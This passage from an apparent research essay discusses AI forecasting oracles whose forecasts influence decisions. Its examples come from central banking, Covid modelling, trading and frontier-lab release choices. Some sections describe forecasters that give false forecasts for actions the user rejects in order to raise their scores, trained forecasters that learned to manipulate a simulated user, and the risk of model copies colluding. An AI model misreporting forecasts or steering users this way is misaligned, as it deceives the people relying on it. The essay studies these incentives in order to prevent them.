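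Taylor also describes a subtler problem. The market path has recently overpredicted the Bank's rate because it includes a risk premium. Had rates followed that path, inflation should have fallen below 2 per cent. The published forecasts kept inflation near the target, which made sense only if demand was about to pick up, and it did not. From February 2025 to February 2026 the forecasts erred persistently in one direction. The staff and committee who made them knew what message a forecast of missing the target would send. An oracle rewarded only for accuracy when its forecast is erased unread has no incentive to steer that forecast towards the target.

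### When the effect is uncertain

Even a perfect baseline forecast would leave the Bank unsure of $k$. William Brainard worked out in 1967 what a policymaker should do about this kind of uncertainty. Let $\bar k$ be the average estimate of the effect and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, and suppose the forecast itself gives no clue to the effect. If the user departs from its default by $d = a - a_0$, the expected squared miss is

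$$(o - T + \bar k\,d)^2 + \sigma^2 d^2.$$

The second term grows with the size of the departure, so the user should stop before the first term reaches zero. The best departure is

$$d = -\frac{\bar k\,(o - T)}{\bar k^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

In the inflation example, $\bar k = -0.5$. If $\sigma$ is also 0.5, the bank should add 2 points instead of 4. Inflation then averages 3 per cent, and the expected squared miss is $1 + 1 = 2$, half of what it would be if the bank kept to its default (4).

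| Standard deviation of the effect | Best addition to the interest rate | Expected squared miss | Expected squared miss if the bank adds 4 points anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 16 |

With a standard deviation of 0.5, the full correction is no better than doing nothing, and with a standard deviation of 1 it is four times worse. A better oracle would not change this, because uncertainty about the background adds to the expected miss but doesn't affect the best action, as long as it is unrelated to the effect. Uncertainty about the effect also lowers the decision value of the forecast, because the user can make less use of it. For a bank whose default was already its best choice without the forecast, a standard deviation of 0.5 halves that value.

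Brainard's result, often summarised as advice to be cautious, here means staying close to the default. The oracle's forecast already includes the default's effects, so only the effects of departing from it are uncertain. If a lab's default is to release a model, the formula favours releasing it near the original date.

An institution that always responds sensibly to events leaves little evidence of what its own actions do. Central banks, for example, tend to raise interest rates when inflation rises, so a simple comparison would suggest that higher rates cause inflation. Economists therefore look for rate changes that were not a response to the economy. The Bank of England's November report collects studies of this kind. Their estimates of how long a rate change takes to have its greatest effect on inflation range from about nine months to four years, and two recent exercises with British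 data put it at about a year. But surprise rate changes have become much smaller since 1992, possibly because the Bank now sets policy more systematically, and small surprises are harder to distinguish from noise.

The delay matters because $k$ depends on the date. Suppose raising the interest rate by one point lowers inflation by only 0.1 points after one year and by 0.5 points after two. To bring inflation down 2 points to its target within a year, a central bank would have to raise the rate by 20 points, which would lower inflation by 10 points after two years. The user therefore has to weigh the outcome over the whole period rather than at a single date.

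A counterfactual oracle can also help the user estimate $k$. Whenever the user reads a forecast and departs from the default policy, they can subtract the forecast from the outcome and divide by the departure. If the bank raises rates 2 points above the default after a forecast of 4 per cent inflation, and inflation turns out to be 3.4 per cent, the estimate is $-0.6/2 = -0.3$. A single case is weak evidence because, if forecasts typically miss by a point, the estimate has a standard error of 0.5. Reducing this to 0.1 takes 25 independent cases. The method fails if the bank reacts to something the oracle overlooked. If the bank raises rates because it has noticed a coming rise in prices that the oracle missed, inflation will exceed the forecast, and the bank will wrongly conclude that its policy is weak.

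### Judging a policy from two statistics

Most policymakers have more than one goal and more than one date to consider. Barnichon and Mesters (2023), in *A Sufficient Statistics Approach for Macro Policy*, show that policymakers can often still find the best policy without a full model of the economy. They need a forecast of each goal under the policy they propose, and an estimate of how a surprise change in policy affects each goal. A counterfactual oracle would supply the forecast if the proposed policy is also the default.

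Let $Y$ be the list of forecast misses, $R$ the list of effects per unit of policy, and $W$ the weights on the different goals. The best change in policy is

$$\delta^* = -(R'WR)^{-1}R'WY.$$

With a single goal this reduces to $-Y/R$, the correction rule. With several, it is the change that leaves the smallest weighted sum of squared misses. Suppose inflation is forecast to be 2 points too high and unemployment 1 point too high, and an extra point of interest lowers inflation by 0.5 and raises unemployment by 0.5. With equal weights,

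$$\delta^* = -\frac{(-0.5)(2) + (0.5)(1)}{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} = 1.$$

The bank adds 1 point, which leaves both misses at 1.5 points and lowers the sum of their squares from 5 to 4.5. If the bank had looked only at inflation and added 4 points, unemployment would have been 3 points too high and the sum would have been 9.

The method works because, in a linear economy, a policy is the best available exactly when no small surprise change to it would improve the forecast outcomes. In the working-paper version, *A Sufficient Statistics Approach for Macro Policy Evaluation* (2022), Barnichon and Mesters applied it to the US Federal Reserve from 1990 to 2018. They took the forecasts from Fed policymakers and estimated the effects of policy changes from how market interest rates moved in the half-hour around each Fed announcement, when little else was likely to move them.

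| Date | Change to the Fed's interest rate, in points | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| June 1990 | −0.11, too small to distinguish from zero | Inflation alone called for +0.7, unemployment alone for −0.2 |
| April 2008 | −0.37 | The Fed had just cut its rate to 2 per cent |
| 2009–13 | About −1 | The rate was already close to zero |

Over the whole period, the average correction, up or down, was a quarter of a point. The April 2008 result is the most useful test because it relies only on what the Fed knew then, five months before the financial crisis peaked. It is not conclusive, because the 2008 correction differs from zero only at the 68 per cent confidence level. From 2009 the formula recommended a rate that the Fed could not set, so it would have had to use other tools, such as promises about future rates. Barnichon and Mesters (2026) extend the approach in *Policy evaluation with sufficient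 macro statistics* and use it to assess the European Central Bank from 1999 to 2023.

Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf extend this in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (2023) to ask what would have happened under a different policy rule, such as one that responds twice as strongly to inflation. The bank can again work out the answer from forecasts and measured effects alone, provided that the rule affects people's behavior only through current and expected interest rates. An exact answer requires knowing the effects of announcements about every future date, because a new rule changes the whole expected path of rates. The bank has evidence on only a few kinds of announcement, so it can only approximate.

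The effects may also depend on conditions. In 2022, when British inflation was high, 36 per cent of firms in a Bank of England survey changed their prices every month, compared with 22 per cent in 2019, and monetary policy seems to have worked faster. Barnichon and Mesters show that the formula still holds if the effect varies with conditions already settled when the bank decides, as long as the bank uses the effect for those conditions.

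### Large investors

Investors who trade in bulk face the same problem on a smaller scale. A fund that sells many shares pushes the price down, so it forecasts the price without the sale, then adjusts that forecast using a model of its own price impact. *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss, 2001) presents the standard model. It separates permanent impact, which lowers the price for everyone from then on, from temporary impact, which lowers only the price the seller receives while selling quickly.

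Suppose a fund has to sell a million shares and expects the price to stay at £50 if it doesn't sell. Selling them all permanently lowers the price by £1. Selling at a rate of a million a day costs a further £2 a share, and selling more slowly costs proportionately less. The price also moves at random by about £1 a day. If the fund sells at a steady pace, the permanent impact costs it an average of 50p a share.

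| Time taken to sell | Average price received | Typical random variation in proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| One day | £50 − £0.50 − £2.00 = £47.50 | £0.58 million |
| Five days | £50 − £0.50 − £0.40 = £49.10 | £1.29 million |

Selling slowly earns £1.6 million more on average but exposes the fund to the market for longer. Almgren and Chriss find the schedule that best balances cost against risk.

A fund that got its forecast from a counterfactual oracle would first have to check its default, which is what it would do if the oracle's answer were erased. If the default is to sell half the shares, the forecast price at the end is £49.50, which already includes half the permanent impact. Subtracting the full £1 from that would count this half twice. The fund could avoid the error by making "no sale" its default, if it was really prepared to keep the shares after an erasure.

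Investors can estimate the effects of their own actions far better than a central bank can, because they trade every day and can compare thousands of past orders. But most of those orders were small and placed in normal markets. If other traders discover that a large fund has to sell, they may sell first, and the price will fall further than the fund would estimate from its records.

### When people respond to the policy itself

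In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas made this objection to economic policymaking in general. An estimate of $k$ describes how people behaved under the old policy. Their behaviour depended on what they expected the government to do, so a new policy may change the effect the government was counting on. If firms trust a central bank to bring inflation back to 2 per cent, they may hardly raise their prices after an oil shock. If the bank starts to tolerate inflation because it has estimated that prices respond so little to oil shocks, firms may lose that trust and raise their prices.

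An oracle user who adopts a correction rule is adopting a new policy. A central bank that used to act on a committee's judgement and now corrects an AI's forecast by formula will respond differently to the same events, and firms will learn to expect this. Barnichon and Mesters consider an economy that can switch between a regime in which people trust the inflation target and one in which they don't. Their test still detects a bad policy, because a tiny policy change would not trigger a switch. But the full correction might trigger one. The measured effects of policy would then no longer apply, so the bank can know that its policy is wrong without being able to calculate the right one.

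Eric Leeper and Tao Zha proposed a way to tell how much this matters, in *Modest Policy Interventions* (2003). They call an intervention modest if it is close enough to the usual variation in policy that people have no reason to think the policy has changed. The test divides the effect of the planned surprises on the forecast by the standard deviation of the effects that ordinary surprises have over the same period. If the result is above about 2 in either direction, people will probably notice. For $n$ surprises $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n$ that all affect the outcome equally, and ordinary surprises with standard deviation $s$, this is

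$$\eta = \frac{\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_n}{s\sqrt{n}}.$$

If a central bank's ordinary surprises are about 0.25 points per quarter, one surprise increase of that size would score 1. Four in a row would score 2, because four surprises in the same direction look less like chance. The 2-point increase from Brainard's formula would score 8 if made all at once and 2.8 if spread over eight quarters. The average correction that Barnichon and Mesters found for the Fed, 0.25 points, would pass.

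Leeper and Zha concluded that many of the interventions the Fed routinely considered were modest but still large enough to matter, so the correction rule can be useful despite the Lucas critique. But the critique makes the rule least reliable when the forecast is far from the target, which is when a powerful user most wants to act. The rule may also fail for an intervention that passes the test, because people may react to the announcement that a central bank now follows an AI even if its interest rates hardly change.

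### Decisions without a precedent

A frontier lab deciding whether to delay a new kind of model has no ordinary variation from which to estimate the effect of a delay. Earlier releases are a poor guide because those models were less capable and faced different competitors. Suppose an oracle forecasts 40 serious AI-assisted cyberattacks over the next three years if the lab releases its model on schedule, and the lab wants no more than 10. The correction rule gives a delay of 3 months if each month of delay prevents 10 attacks, and 30 months if each prevents one. If criminals would use a rival's model instead, no delay is long enough, and if that model has weaker safeguards, a delay could increase the number of attacks.

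Brainard's formula would still give an answer if the lab quantified its uncertainty. If the lab thinks a month's delay prevents 3 attacks on average, with a standard deviation of 6, the formula gives a delay of 2 months instead of 10. But the formula relies on the squared miss, which treats 5 attacks too few as just as bad as 5 too many. If every attack does the same harm, the lab should compare the average harm a delay prevents with the delay's downsides, and the spread of its estimates doesn't matter.

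That comparison may not require a full estimate of the effect. Say an attack does £20 million of harm and a month's delay costs £100 million. The delay is worth it if it prevents more than 5 attacks a month on average, so the lab only has to judge whether it would prevent more or fewer than that.

Sometimes the baseline forecast alone is enough to reject a delay. If the oracle forecasts only 4 attacks, their total harm is £80 million, so preventing all of them would save less than a one-month delay costs. The same reasoning misled the lab that dropped its safeguards, but it is sound here because the default does not include the delay. If the oracle forecasts 40 attacks, the harm is £800 million, which rules out only delays of more than 8 months. To choose among shorter delays, the lab still needs to know how many attacks each would prevent.

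## Asking for a forecast under each available action

A lab that cannot estimate how many cyberattacks a month's delay would prevent could ask the oracle to forecast the number of attacks if the lab releases its model on schedule, if it waits three months and if it waits six. A set of forecasts like this, with one for each action the user might take, is called an action-conditional forecast. If the lab could trust the forecast for every option, it would not need a statement of its default or an estimate of its own influence.

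### When the action is the only route to the outcome

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) explains the advantage with a simplified Covid-19 example. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large wave of infections is above one half. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without it the wave always comes. Any forecast they receive will therefore be wrong. If it is 80 per cent, they act and there is no wave, while if it is 30 per cent, they do nothing and the wave is certain.

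The problem disappears if the forecaster gives a 100 per cent chance of a wave without distancing and a zero per cent chance with it. The policymakers choose distancing and there is no wave, as forecast. Both numbers would also have been right if the policymakers had ignored them.

Let $F$ be the forecast, $A$ the action and $Y$ the outcome. Boeken and colleagues call the outcome given the action forecast-invariant if

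$$P(Y\mid A,\mathrm{do}(F)) = P(Y\mid A),$$

where $\mathrm{do}(F)$ means that somebody issues the forecast $F$. Once we know which action the user took, knowing which forecast it read tells us nothing more about the outcome.

Their existence theorem uses only a causal diagram, not the size of any effect. It guarantees a correct action-conditional forecast exactly when the action blocks every path between the forecast and the outcome. If some path bypasses the action, then some set of effects that fits the diagram has no correct forecast. The founder whose investors read her forecast faces such a path, because the investors' confidence affects her company whatever she does. The theorem does not rule out a correct forecast in her case.

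The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. The forecast for a restaurant can then influence what the diner orders there, and so how good the meal is. "If we delay the release" is too broad in the same way, because the forecast may influence whether the lab delays for one month or twelve.

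### The Imperial College forecasts of March 2020

The British government received a forecast of this kind at the start of the pandemic. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March, simulated the spread of Covid-19 through the households, schools and workplaces of Great Britain under various policies. The table also includes the figure for mitigation from a summary by Imperial College London, where Ferguson's group worked, and the ranges from *Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities*.

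| Policy | Predicted deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| No measures, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 (range 410,000 to 550,000) |
| Mitigation: isolation of cases, quarantine of their households, distancing for the over-70s | About 250,000 |
| The full set of measures, including distancing for everyone | 20,000 (range 5,600 to 48,000) |

Ferguson and colleagues also predicted that even under the best mitigation policy, peak demand for critical care beds would be about eight times capacity. They recommended suppression, which meant distancing for the whole population, for countries that could achieve it.

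The famous figure of 510,000 deaths assumed no measures and no change in behaviour, which the report itself called unlikely, so it was not a baseline forecast. The government's policy at the time was mitigation, according to Channel 4 News' *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020). A counterfactual oracle would have had to predict how long ministers would keep to that policy as the hospitals filled up, and its single answer might have fallen anywhere between the second and third rows. Ministers needed to know how many deaths a lockdown could prevent, and they could not have learned that from this answer.

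*Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities* says that the government based its decisions about control measures on the Imperial modelling. The effect of this report is harder to judge, because similar advice was already circulating. Channel 4 News obtained a paper dated 9 March in which Steven Riley, also of Imperial, urged the government to abandon mitigation. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) heard that Neil Ferguson emailed a paper on the timing of measures to an adviser in Number 10 on 10 March, and was extremely keen for the Prime Minister to see it. The lockdown began on 23 March.

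Nobody can check the first row of the table against events, because every government in Britain acted. The last row is only slightly easier to check. According to *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, England alone had 45,130 deaths by 1 June, more than twice the best estimate for all of Great Britain. But the government didn't follow any of the simulated policies exactly, so the excess could be due to differences in policy or errors in the model.

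*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* estimates that locking down a week earlier would have prevented 34,385 deaths in England. The Inquiry's figure, taken from modelling by Ferguson's team, is 23,000. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that two professors, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. Both figures suggest that an earlier lockdown would have saved many lives, but they come from models of events that never happened.

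The forecasts could also affect the outcome by reaching the public. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* describes the press coverage, including one account that called the briefing "jaw-dropping" and the data "terrifying". Some people who read this probably stayed at home before anyone ordered them to. If so, mitigation would have led to fewer deaths with the forecast public than if ministers had read it in private, so the forecast for mitigation was not forecast-invariant.

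### Why forecasts for rejected actions can be false

Ferguson and colleagues had scientific reputations to protect, but for an AI only the score counts. The user can score only the forecast for the action they take.

Hudson illustrates how dangerous this can be with a hospital patient who has a 90 per cent chance of dying with ordinary care and 20 per cent with extra care. Suppose one forecaster predicts the chance of death under each treatment, the hospital chooses the treatment with the lower forecast, and the forecaster's score is the negative squared error.

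| Forecast with ordinary care | Forecast with extra care | What the hospital does | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% (true) | Gives extra care | −0.16 |
| 90% | 95% (false) | Gives ordinary care | −0.09 |

The false forecast earns the better score because a death with a 90 per cent chance is easier to predict than one with a 20 per cent chance. No such patient gets extra care, so the only forecast the hospital can check is the accurate one, and it never finds out that the 95 per cent was false.

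Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the user always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can make a single forecaster reliably reveal the best action. Boeken and colleagues add that even the forecast for the chosen action may be false. If accurate forecasts would lead the user to choose an action whose results are hard to predict, the forecaster may have to misstate both forecasts to get the higher score.

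A counterfactual oracle has no such reason to lie, because nobody acts on the answers that count towards its score. But when an answer is erased, the user follows a default policy, so only the forecast for that policy is scored. If the hospital's default is ordinary care, a forecast of 95 per cent for extra care neither raises nor lowers the oracle's score.

### Random choice

One remedy is to give every action some chance of being taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the user to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which question the assistant will mark, they neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by choosing the question at random and giving more weight to questions that were less likely to be chosen.

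Let $r_a$ be the probability that the user takes action $a$, and let $o_a$ be the forecast for that action. The user divides the score by the probability, so the forecaster receives $S(F,o_a)/r_a$. Its expected score is then

$$\sum_a r_a\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[S(F,o_a)\mid a]}{r_a} = \sum_a \mathbb{E}[S(F,o_a)\mid a].$$

The probabilities cancel out, so the forecaster's expected score is the same as if the user had taken every action and scored every forecast. The forecaster therefore gains nothing by influencing which action the user takes.

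Suppose the hospital gives the treatment with the better forecast 99 times in 100 and the other one the rest of the time. True forecasts now have an expected score of $-0.09-0.16=-0.25$. The false forecast of 95 per cent is tested in only about 1 case in 100, but its score is then multiplied by 100, so it contributes −0.72 to the expected score. This lowers the total to $-0.09-0.72=-0.81$.

The drawback is that one patient in a hundred gets the treatment that looks worse. Chen and colleagues prove that a user who wants this guarantee must give every action some probability of being taken, however bad it looks. The probability can be as small as the user likes, but the weights grow as it shrinks. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of being taken, the forecast for it is almost never scored, and when it is, the score is multiplied by a million. Hudson points out that training on such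 rare events takes an enormous amount of data, and that people may be unable to commit to taking an action if it is bad enough.

### A share in the result

The user could also reward the forecaster for good results instead of accurate forecasts. If the hospital awards one point for each patient who survives, the forecaster earns 0.8 points on average by advising extra care and 0.1 by advising ordinary care. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study what a user can learn this way from one expert without choosing actions at random. They find that the user can reward the expert for naming the best action and for stating its expected value, but in general for nothing else, because any further reward for predicting the details would make predictable actions more attractive to recommend.

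They describe the reward as selling the expert shares in the user's project at rising prices. In a simple version, an expert who reports an expected value of $m$ receives

$$m\,y - \tfrac{1}{2}m^2,$$

where $y$ is the value the user actually obtains. The first term is the return on $m$ shares and the second is what they cost. Suppose one project has an expected value of 6 and another of 4. Recommending the first and reporting 6 earns 18 on average. Exaggerating its value to 8 earns only 16, and recommending the second earns at most 8.

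Boeken and colleagues show how to get a full forecast for the recommended action if the user knows that the best action beats every other by some minimum amount. The user adds a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse action worth recommending.

The user doesn't need to value every possible outcome in advance, but it has to score the one that happens. This is risky with a very capable AI. A lab that rewards its oracle for a low count of reported attacks also rewards advice that discourages victims from reporting them. Counterfactual oracles are meant to have no incentive to influence the world, and rewarding them for the result gives them one.

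### Two competing forecasters

Hudson proposes asking two or more forecasters the same questions and rewarding each for being more accurate than the others. With two forecasters, the first one's score is

$$S_1 = s(p_{1,a}, y) - s(p_{2,a}, y),$$

where $a$ is the action taken, $y$ the outcome, $p_{1,a}$ and $p_{2,a}$ the two forecasts for that action, and $s$ a proper scoring rule. The second forecaster gets the opposite, so the scores always add up to zero. Steering the user towards a predictable action no longer pays, because it makes the rival's task easier too.

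The user also needs a rule for disagreements, and in Hudson's main version the user believes the more favourable forecast for each action. Suppose both forecasters give the patient a 95 per cent chance of dying with extra care. If one switches to the true figure of 20 per cent, the hospital believes it and gives the extra care. Expected scores on the underlying rule are then −0.16 for the honest forecaster and −0.72 for its rival. The honest forecaster therefore gains 0.56 by reporting the true figure, which makes the shared lie unstable.

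Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the user takes its most preferred action and the forecasts for that action are true. An equilibrium here is a state in which no forecaster can do better by changing only its own answers. The user doesn't have to choose at random or score its own satisfaction. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind guarantee this result. A user with many options can compare one half with the other and repeat with the preferred half, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 options.

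The experiments used an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random settings determined how likely each outcome was. A simulated user favoured the actions whose forecasts implied the highest expected value, and the training was designed to let the forecaster learn from its effect on the user's choice.

| Training | Accuracy for the chosen action | Accuracy across all actions | Value to the user |
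|---|---|---|---|
| One forecaster, ordinary score | Highest | Rose, then fell sharply | Stopped rising early |
| Competition with an identical copy | Rose | Rose | Kept rising |
| Competition between two slightly different predictions from one model | Rose | Rose | Kept rising |

In a second experiment, Hudson started with forecasters that had already learned to manipulate the user. Competition between two slightly different predictions reduced the manipulation faster and further than did ordinary training in which the forecaster could not influence the choice. The main results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, the number of forecasters or the way the user combined their answers.

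The theory assumes that the forecasters all know the same things, and the experiments are far simpler than the decisions governments face. A lab would also have to worry about collusion. If two copies of one model each expect the other to give the same answer, they will expect a score of zero whatever they say, so they have no reason to be accurate. Hudson's training avoids this by treating the other copy's answer as fixed. Competition also does not help if the forecast affects the outcome other than through the choice of action. If depositors hear that one forecaster expects a bank to fail, they may panic and cause the failure, which would raise that forecaster's score and lower its rival's.

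### Acting at random after an erasure

Armstrong's contest for oracle questions produced a way to combine random choice with erasure. In *Contest*, Armstrong imagines a funder with a million possible projects on AI safety. The funder asks the oracle which team it expects to outperform the others most consistently. If an erasure hides the answer, the funder promises to pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare their results. Wei Dai's entry asks the oracle what would happen if the user took a certain action $X$, with the promise "in the event of erasure, actually do X".

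For a list of actions, the user fixes a probability $p_a$ for each one beforehand. After an erasure, a lottery with these probabilities picks the action, the user carries it out, and the automatic scorer checks the forecast for that action. With an erasure probability of $\varepsilon$, the oracle's expected reward is

$$\varepsilon\sum_a p_a\,\mathbb{E}[S(F,o_a)\mid E,a].$$

The oracle cannot affect $\varepsilon$ or $p_a$, so its best answer for each action is the true expectation $\mathbb{E}(F\mid E,a)$. It doesn't need the weights that Chen and colleagues use, because its answer has no effect on the lottery. When there is no erasure, the user reads all the forecasts and takes the best action every time.

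The weakness is that each action is rarely tested. If one answer in a hundred is erased and the user then picks at random among ten policies, each policy is tried once in 1,000 consultations on average. A lab that asks 50 questions a day would try each policy about every 20 days, while a ministry that asks four a year would take about 250 years. In Armstrong's example, any particular team would receive random funding once in 50 million consultations, so the oracle could learn only what successful teams have in common.

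Wei Dai's version tests each action more often, but a user who asks about ten actions separately, each with its own 1 per cent chance of erasure, has a nearly 10 per cent chance of having to carry one out. The user should therefore ask only about actions it is prepared to take.

### Which decisions a lottery can make

A lab could reasonably choose a project to fund at random occasionally. Suppose the best of ten research projects is worth £2 million more than the average one. Funding a random project after one consultation in a hundred costs the lab £20,000 per consultation on average, which may be a fair price for reliable forecasts of all ten. The lab would consider all ten projects anyway, and if a bad one is chosen, the lab can stop funding it after a year.

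A state cannot treat a war this way. If one of its ten options is a war that would kill 100,000 people, the lottery would kill an average of 100 people per consultation, even if no minister would choose war after reading the forecasts. Officials would almost certainly refuse to start a war because the lottery selected it, and if the oracle predicts that they will refuse, its forecast for war never affects its score.

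The state could leave war out of the lottery, but then it would have no properly scored forecast of war. The same applies to many of the decisions that matter most to a powerful user, such as shutting down a banking system or releasing a model with dangerous capabilities. Hudson's competing forecasters partly solve this problem, because the user can limit its random choices to actions it finds acceptable and still reward honest forecasts for all of those. The forecasts for unacceptable actions may be inaccurate, but in equilibrium they don't mislead the user into choosing one.

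Another possibility is to train the oracle on smaller decisions and hope its skill carries over. An employment ministry could randomise offers of job training in 300 local offices, score thousands of forecasts about them, and then ask the oracle what a national programme would do. This is reasonable when the effect of the large decision is close to the combined effects of many small ones. It is much weaker when scale changes the effect. Training that helps one job-seeker get ahead of another may do little for total employment, and no number of local trials would show this if each office trained only a few people.

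*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests scoring forecasts of something the user can observe for every action, including the actions the user rejects. A lab choosing among ten safeguards might run a small trial of each and score the oracle on all ten trials. A defence ministry might play a war game for every option. The lab or ministry can then choose freely, since its choice doesn't affect the scores. But the oracle is rewarded for predicting the trial or the game. If war games overstate the chances of the side that pays for them, an accurate forecast of the game will be too optimistic about the war.

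Good scores on small questions also don't guarantee honest answers to large ones. Hudson lists one way manipulation could arise as a model trained only on past events, which it could not influence, behaving differently once it can influence events. Users who will never randomise a decision have to rely on the oracle generalising well, which the scores cannot confirm.

### When others respond to the reason for an action

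Even a well-tested forecast for an action can be wrong if other people care why the user acted. Suppose a regulator wants to know what would happen if it inspected a certain bank. After an erasure, a lottery sends the inspectors. Depositors know that the visit is random, so nothing happens, and the oracle learns that inspections are harmless. But when the regulator sends inspectors after reading the forecasts, depositors take the same kind of visit as a sign that the oracle expects trouble, and they withdraw their money.

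The regulator can reduce the problem by keeping the erasure and the lottery secret. If only one inspection in a hundred is random and nobody outside can tell which, depositors will react to all of them in much the same way. The erased episodes then include the panic, and the forecasts become accurate for deliberate inspections too. This works only if a random action looks like something the institution might have chosen. If a lab suddenly postpones a model that its staff consider safe, they will know a lottery was the reason, and the lab's rivals may soon find out.

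### Correlation and the debate about futarchy

A forecast of what will happen if the user takes an action can also differ from a forecast of what the action will cause. Suppose a lab's next model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. The lab's testers will find out which, but the oracle makes its forecast without that information.

| Model | Attacks if released on schedule | Attacks if delayed |
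|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 60 | 40 |
| Safe | 10 | 5 |
| Average | 35 | 22.5 |

A delay prevents attacks in both cases, 12.5 on average. But suppose the lab normally delays a model only when its testers find it dangerous. An oracle that learns from these decisions will correctly forecast 40 attacks if the lab delays and 10 if it doesn't. A manager who treats the difference as the effect of a delay will conclude that delays cause 30 extra attacks. Boeken and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that nothing affects both the action and the outcome. A lab that acts on information the oracle lacks violates this assumption, whether it scores one forecaster or two competing ones.

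The same objection applies to futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to let conditional markets choose government policies. Traders bet on the outcome if a policy goes ahead, and the market cancels their bets if it doesn't. The price therefore also reflects what adopting the policy would reveal about the state of the country. In 2025, the blogger Dynomight called this a fundamental flaw in futarchy, while Hanson considered it a minor one. How much it matters depends on what the decision-makers know that the traders don't. Decision-makers at a frontier lab could know a great deal more than traders, because the lab's test results are often secret.

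Choosing by lottery after an erasure removes the correlation, because the draw doesn't depend on what the testers found. The oracle then does best by forecasting 35 attacks for a release on schedule and 22.5 for a delay, and the difference is the true average effect. The lab may want separate forecasts for dangerous and safe models, since it will know which it has when it decides. Oesterheld and Conitzer allow for such private knowledge by having the expert give a recommendation for each thing the user might observe. The lab could likewise ask what would happen if the testers find danger and it releases the model anyway. To score that forecast, it would have to choose by lottery after an erasure even when the testers have found danger. With a 1 per cent erasure rate and equal chances of delay and release, it would release one in every 200 models that its own testers consider dangerous.

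## Asking for an answer that stays true once it is read

A baseline forecast leaves out the effect of people reading it, and a forecast for each action is reliable only if the forecast affects the outcome only by influencing which action is taken. Neither is much help to a regulator that has to publish its forecast of whether a bank will fail, because depositors will react to the forecast itself. The regulator could instead ask for a self-consistent forecast, one that is still correct after people read and act on it.

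Suppose the bank has a 20 per cent chance of failing this year if nobody reads a forecast about it. If the regulator publishes a probability $p$, some depositors withdraw their money, and the chance of failure becomes

$$R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.$$

The baseline forecast is a 0.2 chance that the bank fails. Publishing that forecast raises the chance to 0.32, so the forecast is no longer true. Publishing 0.32 raises the chance to 0.392, and publishing that raises it to 0.435. The numbers approach 0.5, the only solution of $p = 0.2 + 0.6p$. If the regulator publishes 0.5, the forecast is correct, but the bank is two and a half times as likely to fail as it would be if the regulator published nothing.

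### Morgenstern's doubt and the proofs of 1954

According to *Performative Prediction*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that correct public forecasts of the economy were impossible, because any forecast published with authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. He saw this as a basic difference between forecasting social and natural events.

Two papers answered him in 1954. Herbert Simon's dealt with elections, where a published forecast may win votes for the leader (the bandwagon effect) or for the candidate who is behind (the underdog effect). *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, dealt with prices. They distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. A baseline forecast is a private prediction in this sense. Grunberg and Modigliani asked when a public prediction could still come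 true.

The proof is short if the forecast is a single number between 0 and 1. Let $R(p)$ be the outcome that follows from publishing $p$. At $p = 0$, the gap $R(p) - p$ cannot be negative, because no outcome is below 0. At $p = 1$, it cannot be positive, because no outcome is above 1. If $R$ is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, the gap must be zero at some $p$ from 0 to 1, where the forecast equals the outcome. For forecasts of several quantities, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

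The proof shows that a self-consistent forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this requires knowing how far people will believe the forecast, because the self-consistent answer depends on the degree of belief. If depositors took the regulator only half as seriously, the chance of failure would be $0.2 + 0.3p$ and the self-consistent forecast would be 29 per cent. If the regulator published 50 per cent, its forecast would be 15 points too high. In Palacio-Vera's model, this knowledge matters most when nearly everyone does what they expect others to do, as in a bank run. When enough people in the model do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy, a forecaster who can predict correctly in private can also do so in public without knowing how many people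 will believe the forecast.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a further limit in a model of markets under uncertainty. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Users whose decisions jump

Powerful users often break the continuity condition, because many of their decisions are all or nothing. No forecast is self-consistent for the finance ministry that builds public works only when forecast unemployment is above 7.25 per cent, because unemployment ends up at 6 per cent if it builds and 8 per cent if it doesn't.

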